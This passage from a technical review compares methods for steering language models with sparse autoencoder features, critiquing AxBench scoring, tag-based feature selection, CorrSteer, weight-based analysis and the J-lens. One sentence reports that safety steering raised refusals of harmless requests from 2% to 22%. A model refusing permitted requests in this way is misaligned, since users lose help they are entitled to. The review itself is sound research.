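Arad's group suggest that the unfiltered scores were higher because they sampled different instructions or because a judge model's ratings are unstable. Wu's team took all their instructions from Alpaca-Eval, whereas the re-run used instructions matched to each concept, such as school mathematics problems for mathematical concepts. It's probably easier to work a mathematical concept into the answer to a mathematics problem. The re-run also used a different judge model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

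The scores are also calculated in a different order. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each text's three ratings, then averages the results. Arad and colleagues first averaged each rating over a concept's five test texts, then took the harmonic mean of the three averages. If one steered text is about the concept but ignores the instruction, and another follows the instruction but leaves out the concept, both get zero in AxBench, while Arad and colleagues' method can still give them a positive combined score.

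| | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Text 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average of the ratings | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |

Wu's order gives this pair 0, and Arad's gives it 1.2, although neither text does what the user wanted. The harmonic mean of averages is never lower than the average of harmonic means, so Arad's order can only raise a score or leave it unchanged. Without the individual ratings, we can't tell how much of the difference this explains. Arad's group probably also lowered its scores by picking each feature's strength with the same ratio as in its main experiment, whereas Wu's team picked it by the judge's own score.

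These differences make it risky to compare the filtered features with the other methods, because Arad's group copied the other methods' scores from Wu's paper. At layer 31, they report that filtered SAE features beat all other vector methods, with 0.470 against 0.401 for ReFT-r1. But even their unfiltered features scored 0.387, up from 0.140 in Wu's scoring. ReFT-r1 might also have scored higher if Arad's group had rated its texts with the same judge and calculated its score the same way.

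At layer 20, the paper claims 90.7% of the best method's performance, but that figure is the ratio to LoRA (0.546/0.602). The surrounding text discusses ReFT-r1, which scored 0.630 at this layer, making the ratio 86.7%. The ratio is 70% against LoReFT and 51% against prompting.

### What happens to the concepts that the filter removes

Filtering raises the average by dropping features with low output scores, not by improving any feature, and in AxBench dropping a feature also drops its concept. The paper doesn't report how many of the 500 concepts per layer remain at each threshold. In the main experiment, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features, and 0.1 is ten times higher. That experiment covered all layers, though, and high output scores are rare halfway through the model, where layer 20 is. The scores at layer 20 also fall at 0.01 and then rise sharply at 0.1, as one would expect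 if few concepts were left.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the 500 concepts survive at layer 20. Their average is 0.546, so the other 400 must average

$$\frac{500 \times 0.293 - 100 \times 0.546}{400} \approx 0.23$$

for the overall average to be 0.293. Someone who needs one of those 400 concepts gets no help from the filter. If they count as failures, the filtered method scores 100 × 0.546/500, or about 0.11, on the full benchmark, which is lower than with no filter at all. LoRA's 0.602 is an average over all 500 concepts.

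The remaining concepts may also be easier. A feature can have a high output score only if it strongly promotes one token, and such features probably tend to have simple labels that a judge can recognise from a single word. Prompting and LoRA might do better on those concepts too. A fair comparison would either score every method on the remaining concepts, or keep all 500 and choose, for each one, the feature with the highest output score among several candidates. The second option is closer to what a user would do and to Wu's search for the best detector, but Arad's group didn't run it.

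The same problem affects the gains that Wang and colleagues found from output-score selection within a single layer. Those gains help someone who can choose freely among concepts, or who wants to know which features are worth trying, but they aren't evidence that SAEs can steer towards a concept chosen in advance.

### Labels from Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen kept the benchmark's ratings but replaced the labels. They used posts from 11 forums of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where people tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They treated each SAE feature as a detector and found the tag it detects best, without using a language model to write descriptions.

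For every post, they calculate the share of tokens on which a feature is active. If the share is above a threshold, the feature counts as having detected its topic in that post. They then compare these detections with each tag, using a version of the F1 score:

$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}\cdot\frac{\pi_\ell}{1-\pi_\ell}$$

$TP$ is the number of posts with the tag that the feature detects, $FN$ is the number it misses, and $FP$ is the number of posts without the tag that it flags. The share of posts with the tag is $\pi_\ell$. The constant $\pi_0$ makes scores comparable between common and rare tags, and a low value makes false positives reduce the score more. The value $\pi_0 = 0.001$ was chosen after several were tried.

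For example, if 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", then $\pi_\ell = 0.01$ and $w \approx 10$, so one false alarm counts as much as ten missed posts.

| Threshold | Tagged posts found | Tagged posts missed | False alarms | Ordinary F1 | Calibrated F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 40 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Loose | 80 | 20 | 40 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The ordinary score is about the same for both thresholds, but the calibrated score is clearly higher for the strict one. Jørgensen and Hansen attribute this to people leaving out tags for side topics. A post about applying for a PhD may mention Europe without having "Europe" as a tag, and a strict threshold avoids matching on such passing mentions. For each feature-tag pair, the method uses the threshold that gives the highest score.

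The researchers kept only pairs whose tag appears on at least 50 posts and whose feature has an output score of at least 0.001, then selected the 50 best. They clamped each chosen feature in Gemma 2 9B at 20 strengths and rated the answers to 20 Alpaca-Eval instructions. They tuned the method on layer 32 with seven of the forums. They did not use layer 17 or the forums on chemistry, cooking, computer science and politics for tuning.

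On several forums, the selected features steered about as well as LoRA does in Wu's results. Prompting still scored higher, but the gap mostly closed on the concept rating alone. As a control, Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random features, using the features' Neuronpedia labels, and got scores largely in line with Wu's. This control makes their result easier to interpret than Arad's, because the new procedure didn't raise the scores by itself. They used clamping, even though it had done worse than addition in Wu's tests.

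### How little the output score added

The first stages of this method consider only what features respond to in the input. To see how much the output score contributed, Jørgensen and Hansen removed it and selected features only by how well they matched the tags. Steering became only slightly worse, which they call surprising because correlation doesn't guarantee causation.

Another comparison used the selected features with their old Neuronpedia labels. Even without the output score, these features steered better towards those labels than random features did towards theirs. So the gain does not come only from better names, because matching with tags also picks out features that steer better.

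This is the best evidence that a feature's activations help predict how well it steers. It conflicts directly with Arad's conclusion that they have little predictive power, and it seems to conflict with Wu's search for the best detector. Wu's search used 144 synthetic texts per concept and scored a feature by its highest activation anywhere in a text. The tag method uses real posts by many people, counts how much of a post a feature is active on, and keeps only the closest matches. A single strong activation may come from one word, but a feature that is active through much of a post about baseball has to respond to the topic.

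The ablation is weaker evidence about strict output filtering. Jørgensen and Hansen used a threshold of 0.001, which in Arad's re-run improved steering by 27% at layer 20 but by only 7% at layer 31, next to the layer they used for tuning. A small loss from removing such a loose filter is roughly what one would expect from Arad's figures. Features that match a tag well may also have high output scores, in which case the filter would remove few of them. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't sort their features into perceptual and motor ones, so their result shows that activations can be used to find features that steer, but not that those features lack output weights for their topic.

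The comparison with LoRA is imperfect because the LoRA score comes from Wu's concepts, and LoRA was never trained on the Stack Exchange tags. The tags are short and simple, while Neuronpedia's labels can be long and vague. Prompting scored clearly higher with the tags than with Neuronpedia's labels, probably because the model understood the tags better, so LoRA might have improved as well. Easier labels can't explain all of steering's gain, since they would help prompting and steering alike, and steering gained more on the concept rating.

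Their method also limits which concepts it covers. It keeps only the 50 best matches per forum out of about 131,000 features in each SAE, a stricter selection than Arad's. The minimum of 50 posts favors popular topics, and the researchers suspect that an SAE is more likely to learn a good feature for a topic that appears often in its training text. An obscure concept may therefore have no match.

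Wu and colleagues describe choosing a separate strength for every concept in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen say that Wu's team used one value for all features, and list this as a difference from their own work. The two studies actually differ in how much data they used to choose each strength. Jørgensen and Hansen used 15 texts at a time and tested the strength on the remaining five, in repeated rounds, while Wu and colleagues used five. With so few texts, a noisy rating can easily lead to the wrong strength, so the extra data may have raised Jørgensen and Hansen's scores a little.

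Errors by the judge, GPT-4o-mini, probably lowered these scores. Steering with an "ornithology" feature produced a biography of Walt Disney in which he starts life as a plain bird with thrushes for parents, but the judge gave it a concept rating of 0. It gave the same rating when a "Spain" feature made the model write its code comment and output in Spanish. Both effects were clearly related to the features' concepts. In a small trial, Danish bachelor students gave somewhat higher ratings than GPT-4o-mini, but the researchers found no clear sign that the judge favored one method.

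The result may also be specific to Gemma. Jørgensen and Hansen applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a public set of SAEs, but couldn't steer the model well. They don't know whether the model, the SAEs or their settings were responsible.

### Whether more interpretable SAEs steer better

The studies described so far compare features within a single SAE. Wang and colleagues also compared 90 whole SAEs, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity, to test whether SAEs with more interpretable features are better for steering. They measured interpretability by how well a language model can predict a feature's activations from its activation-based label, and they used AxBench's steering score.

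They summarised the relationship with Kendall's $\tau$. For every pair of SAEs, one checks whether the more interpretable SAE is also the one that steers better:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Over all 4,005 pairs, $\tau$ was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If there are no ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was strongest for Qwen 2.5 3B (0.46) and weakest for Gemma 2 2B (0.22).

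Sparsity may explain part of this correlation. Among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, $\tau$ was 0.54. It fell as more features became active and was negative for the two least sparse groups, at −0.22 and −0.05. When the researchers compared only SAEs of equal sparsity and averaged over the six levels, $\tau$ was 0.17, with an interval that includes zero. An SAE whose labels predict activations well is therefore only slightly more likely to steer well, and perhaps no more likely than another SAE of equal sparsity.

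Wu's results came from relatively dense SAEs, because those had labels on Neuronpedia. Jørgensen and Hansen note that this could help explain the low scores if dense SAEs steer badly. However, they found that sparse and dense SAEs steered about equally well once they had chosen the features by tag.

Wang and colleagues then selected the features whose amplification most changed the model's confidence in its next tokens, a method that had beaten the output score in their earlier comparison. They report that after this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering disappeared and sometimes became negative. Less interpretable SAEs may contain more features with no effect, which lower their average steering score until the selection removes them. But in the overview of their method, Wang and colleagues describe the final comparison as one between interpretability and the gain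 from selection. A lack of correlation with the gain would be a weaker finding, because the steering scores themselves could still be correlated with interpretability.

The paper reports that this selection beats the output score by 52.52% on average. The average scores given earlier differ by 41%, 13% and 37% for the three models. The 52.52% may be an average of the gains for individual SAEs, where a small improvement on a very low starting score can be a large percentage gain.

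### Choosing features by the text that the model writes

In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) select features by their activations while the model writes, whereas most activation-based methods use text that the model reads. They have the model answer a set of questions, record each feature's highest activation over the generated tokens, and correlate it with whether the answer was right. They steer with the most positively correlated features, and set each one's strength to its average activation in correct answers, which keeps it within the feature's ordinary range.

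In principle, this should favor motor features such as "say smile", which can be active during generation even if nothing in the prompt relates to smiles. But the separation is incomplete because every generated token becomes input for the next step, so a perceptual feature for smiles will activate as soon as the model has written "smile".

*CorrSteer* was not tested on AxBench, and most of its tasks have right answers rather than concepts for the model to express. Steering with one feature from each layer raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 52.2% to 55.5%, about the same as with fine-tuning (55.8%). Steering changed 879 answers and made 21% of them wrong, while fine-tuning changed 2,724 and made 41% of them wrong.

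On a safety test, the model refused 60% of harmful requests, up from 46%, but it also refused 22% of harmless ones, up from 2%. At twice the default strength, refusals of harmful requests fell to 7.5% as the model's text became incoherent.

Steering with random features, or with features chosen using shuffled labels, cut accuracy on MMLU to 6%. That is far below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that these features stopped the model from giving usable answers. The controls show that choosing features by correlation works better than choosing them at random, but they don't test whether recording activations on generated tokens works better than recording them on the prompt, which is the part of the method most relevant to motor features.

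### Adding features that write in similar directions

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) starts from methods that steer with a hundred or more features at once. These methods compare activations on wanted and unwanted outputs, such as polite and toxic replies, and keep the features that differ most. The researchers found that this ranking does not always select the best set. When they kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from ranks 50 to 150, some of the mixed sets steered better than the top 100.

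They suspect that SAEs often split one concept into several similar features, only some of which rank highly. To correct for this, they supplement each high-ranking feature with the features whose decoder vectors point in the most similar directions, giving less weight to less similar ones. The method therefore combines a ranking based on activations with a comparison of what the features add to the model's internal state. It doesn't use the logit lens or measure any feature's effect on the output.

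The gains were consistent but mostly small. On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers added neighbours to four existing methods on three tasks, and success improved in all 12 cases, by 0.02 to 4.2 percentage points. On Gemma 3 12B, it improved in 11 of 12. The biggest gain was on Llama 2 7B, where success at removing toxicity rose from 80.8% to 85.3% for the method that ranks features by their difference in average activation. (This follows the paper's results table; the text attributes the gain to another method.) Using ten times as many features made steering worse, so the choice of neighbours matters. On the Gemma 2 2B task where the model has to deal with conflicting information, a plain difference-in-means vector, which needs no SAE, scored 60.3%, slightly more than any of the SAE methods with neighbours.

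The tests did not include AxBench, and they measured behaviours such as politeness instead of named concepts. Some of the chosen features have labels that are hard to reconcile with the task. Of the five features ranked highest for reducing toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, one is labelled as anger and one as vulgar language, but the other three are labelled as creativity in art and design, differing values in relationships, and medical test results. For the medical feature, the method added a neighbour labelled as punctuation. Either these features contribute nothing, or they have effects that their activation-based labels leave out. The experiments did not test which is true by steering with each feature separately.

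## Why a feature that recognises a concept may fail to produce it

The texts that activate a feature don't reliably show what it does when amplified, and the steering experiments don't explain why. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) look for an answer in the weights. They compare each feature's encoder vector with the model's input tokens and the feature's decoder vector with the model's output tokens. Neither comparison needs any text or a language model to write labels.

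### Both sides of a feature, read from the weights

A model begins by looking up a vector for each token in a matrix called the embedding, $W_E$. If a feature's encoder vector points in roughly the same direction as a token's embedding, that token tends to activate the feature. Liu and Deng therefore calculate two lists of scores for every feature:

$$\ell_{\text{in}}(f_i) = W_E\, e_i \qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{out}}(f_i) = W_{\text{unembed}}^{\top}\,\text{LN}(d_i)$$

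The output list is the ordinary logit lens, and the input list is the equivalent for the encoder. The input list should work best in early layers, where the residual stream still consists mostly of the current token's embedding.

They then check whether each list makes sense. A list passes if its ten highest-scoring tokens are spelled alike and have similar embeddings, and if the scores are concentrated on a few tokens. For example, one feature from layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B passes with the tokens "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen". The cutoffs are the median values in a reference layer, which is near the beginning of the model for the input list and two thirds of the way through for the output list.

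| | Output lists that pass (average over layers) | Pattern by depth | Input lists that pass | Pattern by depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.0% | High at both ends, low in the middle | 24.7% | The same U-shape |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.6% | High at both ends, low in the middle | 25.2% | The same U-shape |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | Near zero at first, over 50% in the last layer | 8.9% | High at first, negligible after the first third |

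The percentages themselves mean little because they depend on the cutoffs. About half of Gemma's output lists pass with looser cutoffs, and about a tenth with stricter ones. The pattern by depth hardly changes for the output lists but is somewhat less stable for the input lists. The spelling requirement also makes a feature that promotes "doctor", "nurse" and "hospital" less likely to pass, so the test is better at finding features about one word than about one subject.

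Liu and Deng checked the test by having Llama 3 70B judge whether the top five tokens on a list shared a meaning. Its answers closely matched the test's (a Cohen's $\kappa$ of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they included only features that met all three criteria or none. Agreement would probably be lower on features that met one or two.

In Llama, early features respond to particular tokens but promote nothing recognisable, while late features promote particular tokens. This is the division one would expect between perceptual and motor features. In Gemma, the list of tokens a feature detects and the list it promotes give almost the same result at every depth, and an early feature seems to promote the same token it detects.

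Liu and Deng turned features off to test whether the output lists correspond to real effects. They sampled up to 100 features per layer whose output lists passed. For each feature, they ran the model on the text that activates it most, cut off at the point of strongest activation, then set the feature to zero and measured how far the logit of its top token moved. For comparison, they turned off a feature that failed all three criteria, had a decoder vector of about the same length, and was active at the same position.

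| Layer | Median change in the logit | Median change for the comparison feature | Pairs in which the tested feature had the larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 5 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 40 | 7.13 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 30 | 4.64 | 0.09 | 88% |

Across the 16 layers examined, the tested feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. A change of 7.13 logits makes a token about 1,200 times more or less likely relative to the others, so some of these effects are very large.

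The comparison favours the tested feature, though. Both changes are measured on that feature's own top token, which there is no reason to expect the other feature to affect. The two decoder vectors have the same length, but the amount removed also depends on how active each feature is, and only the tested feature was at its peak. The table also gives the size of each change but not its direction. In an early layer of Gemma, turning off a feature for "primary" just after the word "primary" would count as a success whether it made a second "primary" less likely or more likely.

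### One matrix for reading and writing tokens

The models differ because Gemma 2 uses a single matrix for both reading and scoring tokens, an arrangement called tied embeddings, while Llama 3.1 8B uses a separate matrix for each task.

In Gemma's first layers, a feature that means "the current token is $w$" has a decoder vector close to that token's embedding, which is also its unembedding vector $u_w$. Leaving out the rescaling, the logit lens then gives

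$$\text{score}(w) = u_w \cdot \frac{u_w}{\lVert u_w \rVert} = \lVert u_w \rVert, \qquad \text{score}(v) = u_v \cdot \frac{u_w}{\lVert u_w \rVert} = \lVert u_v \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $v$ is any other token and $\theta$ is the angle between the two tokens' vectors. Unless $u_v$ is much longer than $u_w$, the token $w$ gets the top score. In Llama, the decoder vector still points along the input embedding, but the unembedding vector for the same token may point somewhere else entirely, so the logit lens produces an uninformative list.

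The same thing happens in reverse near the end of Gemma, where the residual stream has moved towards the vectors of the tokens the model is about to write. A feature that detects "the next word will be *hair*" needs an encoder vector close to the unembedding of "hair", which is also the word's input embedding. "Hair" will therefore be at the top of the feature's input list, although the feature responds to the model's prediction of the word, not to the word in the text.

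Arad's input score takes its tokens from the logit lens, so it depends on tied embeddings to work in early layers. In Llama, a feature active on every "primary" and nothing else could get an input score near zero, because "primary" might not rank near the top of its logit lens. A version of the score that works on both models would take its tokens from the encoder and the embedding instead. The high input scores in the first half of Gemma are partly due to its tied embeddings and may not appear in every model. The division by depth doesn't depend on tied embeddings, since Llama shows it too when each side of a feature is measured with the matching matrix.

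Tied embeddings might also help explain an earlier result. In Gemma's residual stream, descriptions based on the logit lens predicted what activates a feature almost as well as ordinary labels did, but in Llama they predicted it much less accurately than the labels. Tied embeddings can't be the only cause, because GPT-2 has them too, and the logit lens descriptions were also much less accurate than the labels there.

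Llama and Gemma differ in more than their embeddings. Their SAEs come from different teams, and Llama's have twice as many features. The encoder and decoder vectors of Gemma's features also point in similar directions, with an average cosine of about 0.8, much higher than in Llama. A cleaner test would compare two models that differ only in whether their input and output embeddings share a matrix.

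### Features that direct attention

A feature without a clear list of tokens may still have a precise function. In each attention head, the model computes a query for the current position and a key for every position up to it. The better a position's key matches the query, the more information the head takes from there. Liu and Deng calculate what a feature's decoder vector contributes to the queries and keys of the next layer:

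$$q_i = \text{LN}(d_i)\,W_Q \qquad\qquad k_i = \text{LN}(d_i)\,W_K$$

Query specialists and key hubs are identified by simulating the attention that every feature would give to every other feature. A query specialist gives more than 95% of its attention to ten other features in at least one head. A key hub receives, on average, more than 25% of the attention of the ten features that attend to it most.

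| | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

These shares come from an artificial test in which thousands of features compete at once, whereas perhaps a few hundred are active in a real text. But turning features off in real texts confirmed that the labels are meaningful. In 93% to 100% of pairs, removing a query specialist changed where its head attended more than removing a comparison feature did. Removing a key hub had the larger effect in 88% to 98% of pairs, though the changes were small, at around 0.001 in the average attention from later positions. As before, the comparison features were matched by the length of their decoder vectors, not by how active they were.

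In both Gemma models, attention scores are highest in the middle layers, where the fewest features have clear token lists. Features with clear lists also tend to contribute less to the next layer's attention than other features. The late layers of Llama show the same pattern, but in its early layers the token detectors can have higher attention scores than other features. Liu and Deng suggest that one function of attention is to pass on information about incoming words.

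This offers a reason why some perceptual features might steer badly. Suppose a feature marks one name in a sentence so that later positions can find it. Steering usually adds the feature at every position, which raises every key's match with the query by about the same amount $c$. The softmax that turns these matches $s_j$ into attention cancels the change:

$$\frac{e^{s_j + c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k + c}} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

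If every word carries the mark, the mark no longer makes one word stand out. The cancellation isn't exact in a real model, because keys also depend on position and the model rescales its vectors first. Liu and Deng removed features at one position and didn't steer with them at every position, so their results don't show how often this happens.

### Two routes to the output

A steered feature can affect the next token in two ways. Let $x$ be the residual stream at the steered layer and $G(x)$ the sum of everything the later layers add to it. If we ignore the final rescaling, adding $\alpha\, d$ changes the logit of token $w$ by

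$$\Delta\,\text{logit}(w) = \underbrace{\alpha\, u_w \cdot d}_{\text{direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{u_w \cdot \left[\,G(x + \alpha\, d) - G(x)\,\right]}_{\text{indirect}}$$

The direct effect of adding a feature is its own contribution to the final vector, which the logit lens measures exactly. The indirect effect is the change in what the later layers compute. Those layers learned to use the feature in texts where it normally appears, so they respond to an artificially added feature much as they would if the earlier text had contained the concept.

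An invented example with three tokens shows how the two parts can conflict. All logits start at zero, so each token has a probability of one third.

| | "primary" | "school" | "hair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steering with a "primary" feature** | | | |
| Direct change | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Indirect change | −3 | +4 | 0 |
| Final logit | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.7% | 97.6% | 1.8% |
| **Steering with a "hair" feature** | | | |
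| Direct change | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| Indirect change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Final logit | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Probability | 1.8% | 1.8% | 96.5% |

The probability of "school" is $e^4/(e^{-1} + e^4 + e^0) = 54.6/56.0$, or about 98%. For "hair" it is $54.6/56.6$, or about 96%. The two features move the output equally far, but only "hair" produces the word that its label and logit lens suggest. The "primary" feature has "primary" at the top of its logit lens but makes the model less likely to write it, because a word rarely follows itself. Increasing the strength makes "primary" even less likely. At twice the strength, the logits are −2, 8 and 0, and the probability of "primary" is close to zero.

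Real models aren't linear, and the example is meant only to show that a feature can fail to produce its own word without being weak.

### Later layers and what they add

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced indirect effects of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that stands in for the model's feed-forward layers, and used it to draw graphs of which features influence which others. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. These combine with "say a capital" features to activate "say Austin" features, which make the model more likely to output "Austin". The graph also has shortcuts, including a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin".

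The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features that they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, which is hard to explain unless the later layers had used the California features as information about which state was meant. The intervention would still fail a test of whether it makes the model write "California".

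In one example from their work on poetry, a feature for a word does lead the model to write that word. Claude had to continue a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before it wrote the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active as possible rhymes. Suppressing these and activating a feature for "green" at the line break changed which word the model was likely to put at the end of the second line. The same steering at any other position had no effect. The "green" feature is active on that word in many contexts, including misspellings, so anyone labelling it from its activating texts would call it perceptual.

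The same feature can both recognise a word and plan it, and whether the model then writes the word depends on where in the text the feature becomes active. Steering a perceptual feature at every position might work partly because some of those positions are the right ones. But these examples are hand-picked successes. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and got a satisfying explanation from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

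Direct promotion is the simplest explanation for why motor features steer well, and it is probably right for single words in late layers. It doesn't explain the drawings, where the feature changed coordinates that were not among the tokens it promotes, or the swap from Austin to Sacramento.

A better explanation for "primary" and "school" is that later layers respond as if "primary" were in the prompt, and so predict the word that usually follows it. One could test this by adding "primary" to the end of the prompt without steering, and comparing the next-token probabilities with those of the steered model. If the explanation is right, adding the word and steering should shift the probabilities in the same direction for most perceptual features, and the match should be worse for motor features. Arad's finding that hybrid features often produce a word's usual neighbour supports this explanation,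 but it is based on a small number of word pairs.

### Depth and repetition

Motor features are most common near the end of the model, where few layers remain to alter or undo their direct effect. That could make them look better at steering than they are. Liu and Deng's figures fit this idea. The median change in the top token's logit rises from 0.8 to 7.1 between layers 20 and 40 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 1.2 to 4.6 between layers 16 and 30 of Llama. But features at different layers also differ in what they do and probably in how strongly they activate, so the number of remaining layers is only one possible cause of the rise.

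Depth can't be the whole explanation, because selecting features by output score also helped among late layers alone and within a single layer. To isolate the effect of depth, one would add the same vector at several layers and see where it works best. The vector would have to mean roughly the same thing at each layer, which is easier to assume for neighbouring layers than for distant ones.

Repetition might add to the advantage of motor features. Once a steered model has written "hair", the word is part of the input, so it activates perceptual features for hair and makes the model more likely to continue on that subject through ordinary text prediction. A motor feature starts this process by getting the word into the text, while a perceptual feature that makes "hair" only slightly more likely may never start it.

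But some of what looks like self-reinforcement arises because a word has many chances to appear. If the chance is 1% at each position, the word has an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 20 tokens ($1 - 0.99^{20}$). At 5% per position, this rises to 64%. A modest difference between two features can therefore become a large difference between finished texts, even if the first "hair" has no influence on the second. To separate this effect from self-reinforcement, one could stop steering as soon as the word appears and see whether the text stays on the subject.

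Self-reinforcement also can't explain why motor features have an advantage to begin with. It can at most increase that advantage, because output scores already differ widely at the first token, before the model has written anything.

### Directions for reading and directions for writing

There is also a more general reason why detecting something and producing it can require different vectors. *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging* (Haufe et al., 2014) describes it for brain recordings, distinguishing a filter, which extracts a signal from a set of measurements, from a pattern, which is how the signal appears in them.

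Suppose a model's activations have two coordinates. The first contains a signal $s$, such as how much the text is about rivers, plus something unrelated, $n$, such as how formal it is. The second contains only the formality:

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The best filter for rivers is $w = (1, -1)$, since $x_1 - x_2 = s$. The second coordinate contains nothing about rivers, but the filter weights it as heavily as the first in order to subtract the formality. The pattern is $a = (1, 0)$. Steering by adding the filter lowers $x_2$ by 1 and raises $x_1 - x_2$ by 2, so the text becomes less formal as well as more about rivers. Adding the pattern makes the text more about rivers without changing its formality.

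One can calculate the pattern from the filter with the covariance matrix of the activations, $\Sigma_x$, and the variance of the signal. If $s$ and $n$ are independent and both have a variance of 1, then

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x\, w}{\text{Var}(s)} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The filter and the pattern point the same way only in special cases, such as when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A linear probe is a filter, but Wu's team steered with it in AxBench as if it were a pattern. This is probably one reason it was the worst method for steering despite being among the best for detection.

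*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) makes a related distinction between measuring a concept and intervening on it. It starts from pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". The difference between their unembedding vectors measures the concept in a model's final state, but adding it to that state may change other concepts too. Under certain assumptions, multiplying this difference by the inverse covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors gives the vector for intervening. The theory concerns the last layer, where no further computation follows.

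In an SAE, the encoder vector acts as a filter and the decoder vector resembles a pattern. People steer with the decoder vector, so they already avoid the mistake of steering with a filter such as a probe. The distinction explains why one shouldn't steer with an encoder vector, but not why so many decoder vectors fail. A decoder vector describes everything that usually accompanies a concept in one layer's activations, and later layers may respond to only a small part of that.

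### Middle layers as a place to steer

Lindsey and colleagues' graphs usually run from features for input tokens, through more abstract features in the middle, to features for output tokens. People who steer models often conclude that the middle is the best place to steer, because a feature there represents the concept itself rather than a word in the text or a word about to be written. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, came from a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. This view seems to contradict the claim that motor features steer generation better, since motor features are mostly found in later layers.

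In July 2026 Anthropic released *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which suggests a way to reconcile them. Its authors introduce the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a version of the logit lens that includes indirect effects. For each layer $\ell$ they calculate how a small change in the residual stream $h_\ell$ at one position $t$ alters the final residual stream at that position and later ones, and average over positions and 1,000 texts:

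$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \quad t' \geq t$$

Each token $w$ has a J-lens vector, $u_w^{\top} J_\ell$, which gives the average effect of a small change at layer $\ell$ on that token's logit. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the ordinary logit lens. This amounts to assuming that the later layers add nothing in response to the change. In the last few layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two lenses agree closely. In earlier layers, the J-lens gives meaningful words where the logit lens is less reliable, but in roughly the first third of the model, even the J-lens gives mostly noise.

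By this measure, middle layers can be output-side too. A J-lens vector is defined by the words it makes more likely, now or later in the text, so it nearly fits the definition of a motor feature, but its effect may pass through many other layers. The J-lens paper divides the model into "sensory" layers up to about 38% of its depth, "workspace" layers up to about 92%, and "motor" layers at the end, where the lens mainly shows the next token.

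One of their experiments comes very close to testing why a feature can recognise a concept but fail to produce it. For each concept, they recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about" that concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a part made up of 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of, for example, a sport, and replaced the chosen sport with another using either the J-lens parts or the remainders of the vectors, scaled to the same size.

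| Vector used for the replacement | New item among the model's five most likely answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the two words | 88% |
| J-lens part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

More than nine tenths of each concept vector had almost no effect (5%) on the answer when used alone. This effect fell to zero when the researchers also prevented later layers from converting that part of the vector back into J-lens vectors.

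If SAE features are similar, this would explain much of the trouble with steering. A part with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length ($\sqrt{0.065} \approx 0.25$), so moving the activations one unit in the effective direction requires adding a vector about four units long. Nearly all of the rest of that vector lies in directions that do little to produce the word but may disturb other computations. A feature whose decoder vector lay closer to the J-lens vectors would have the same effect at a lower strength.

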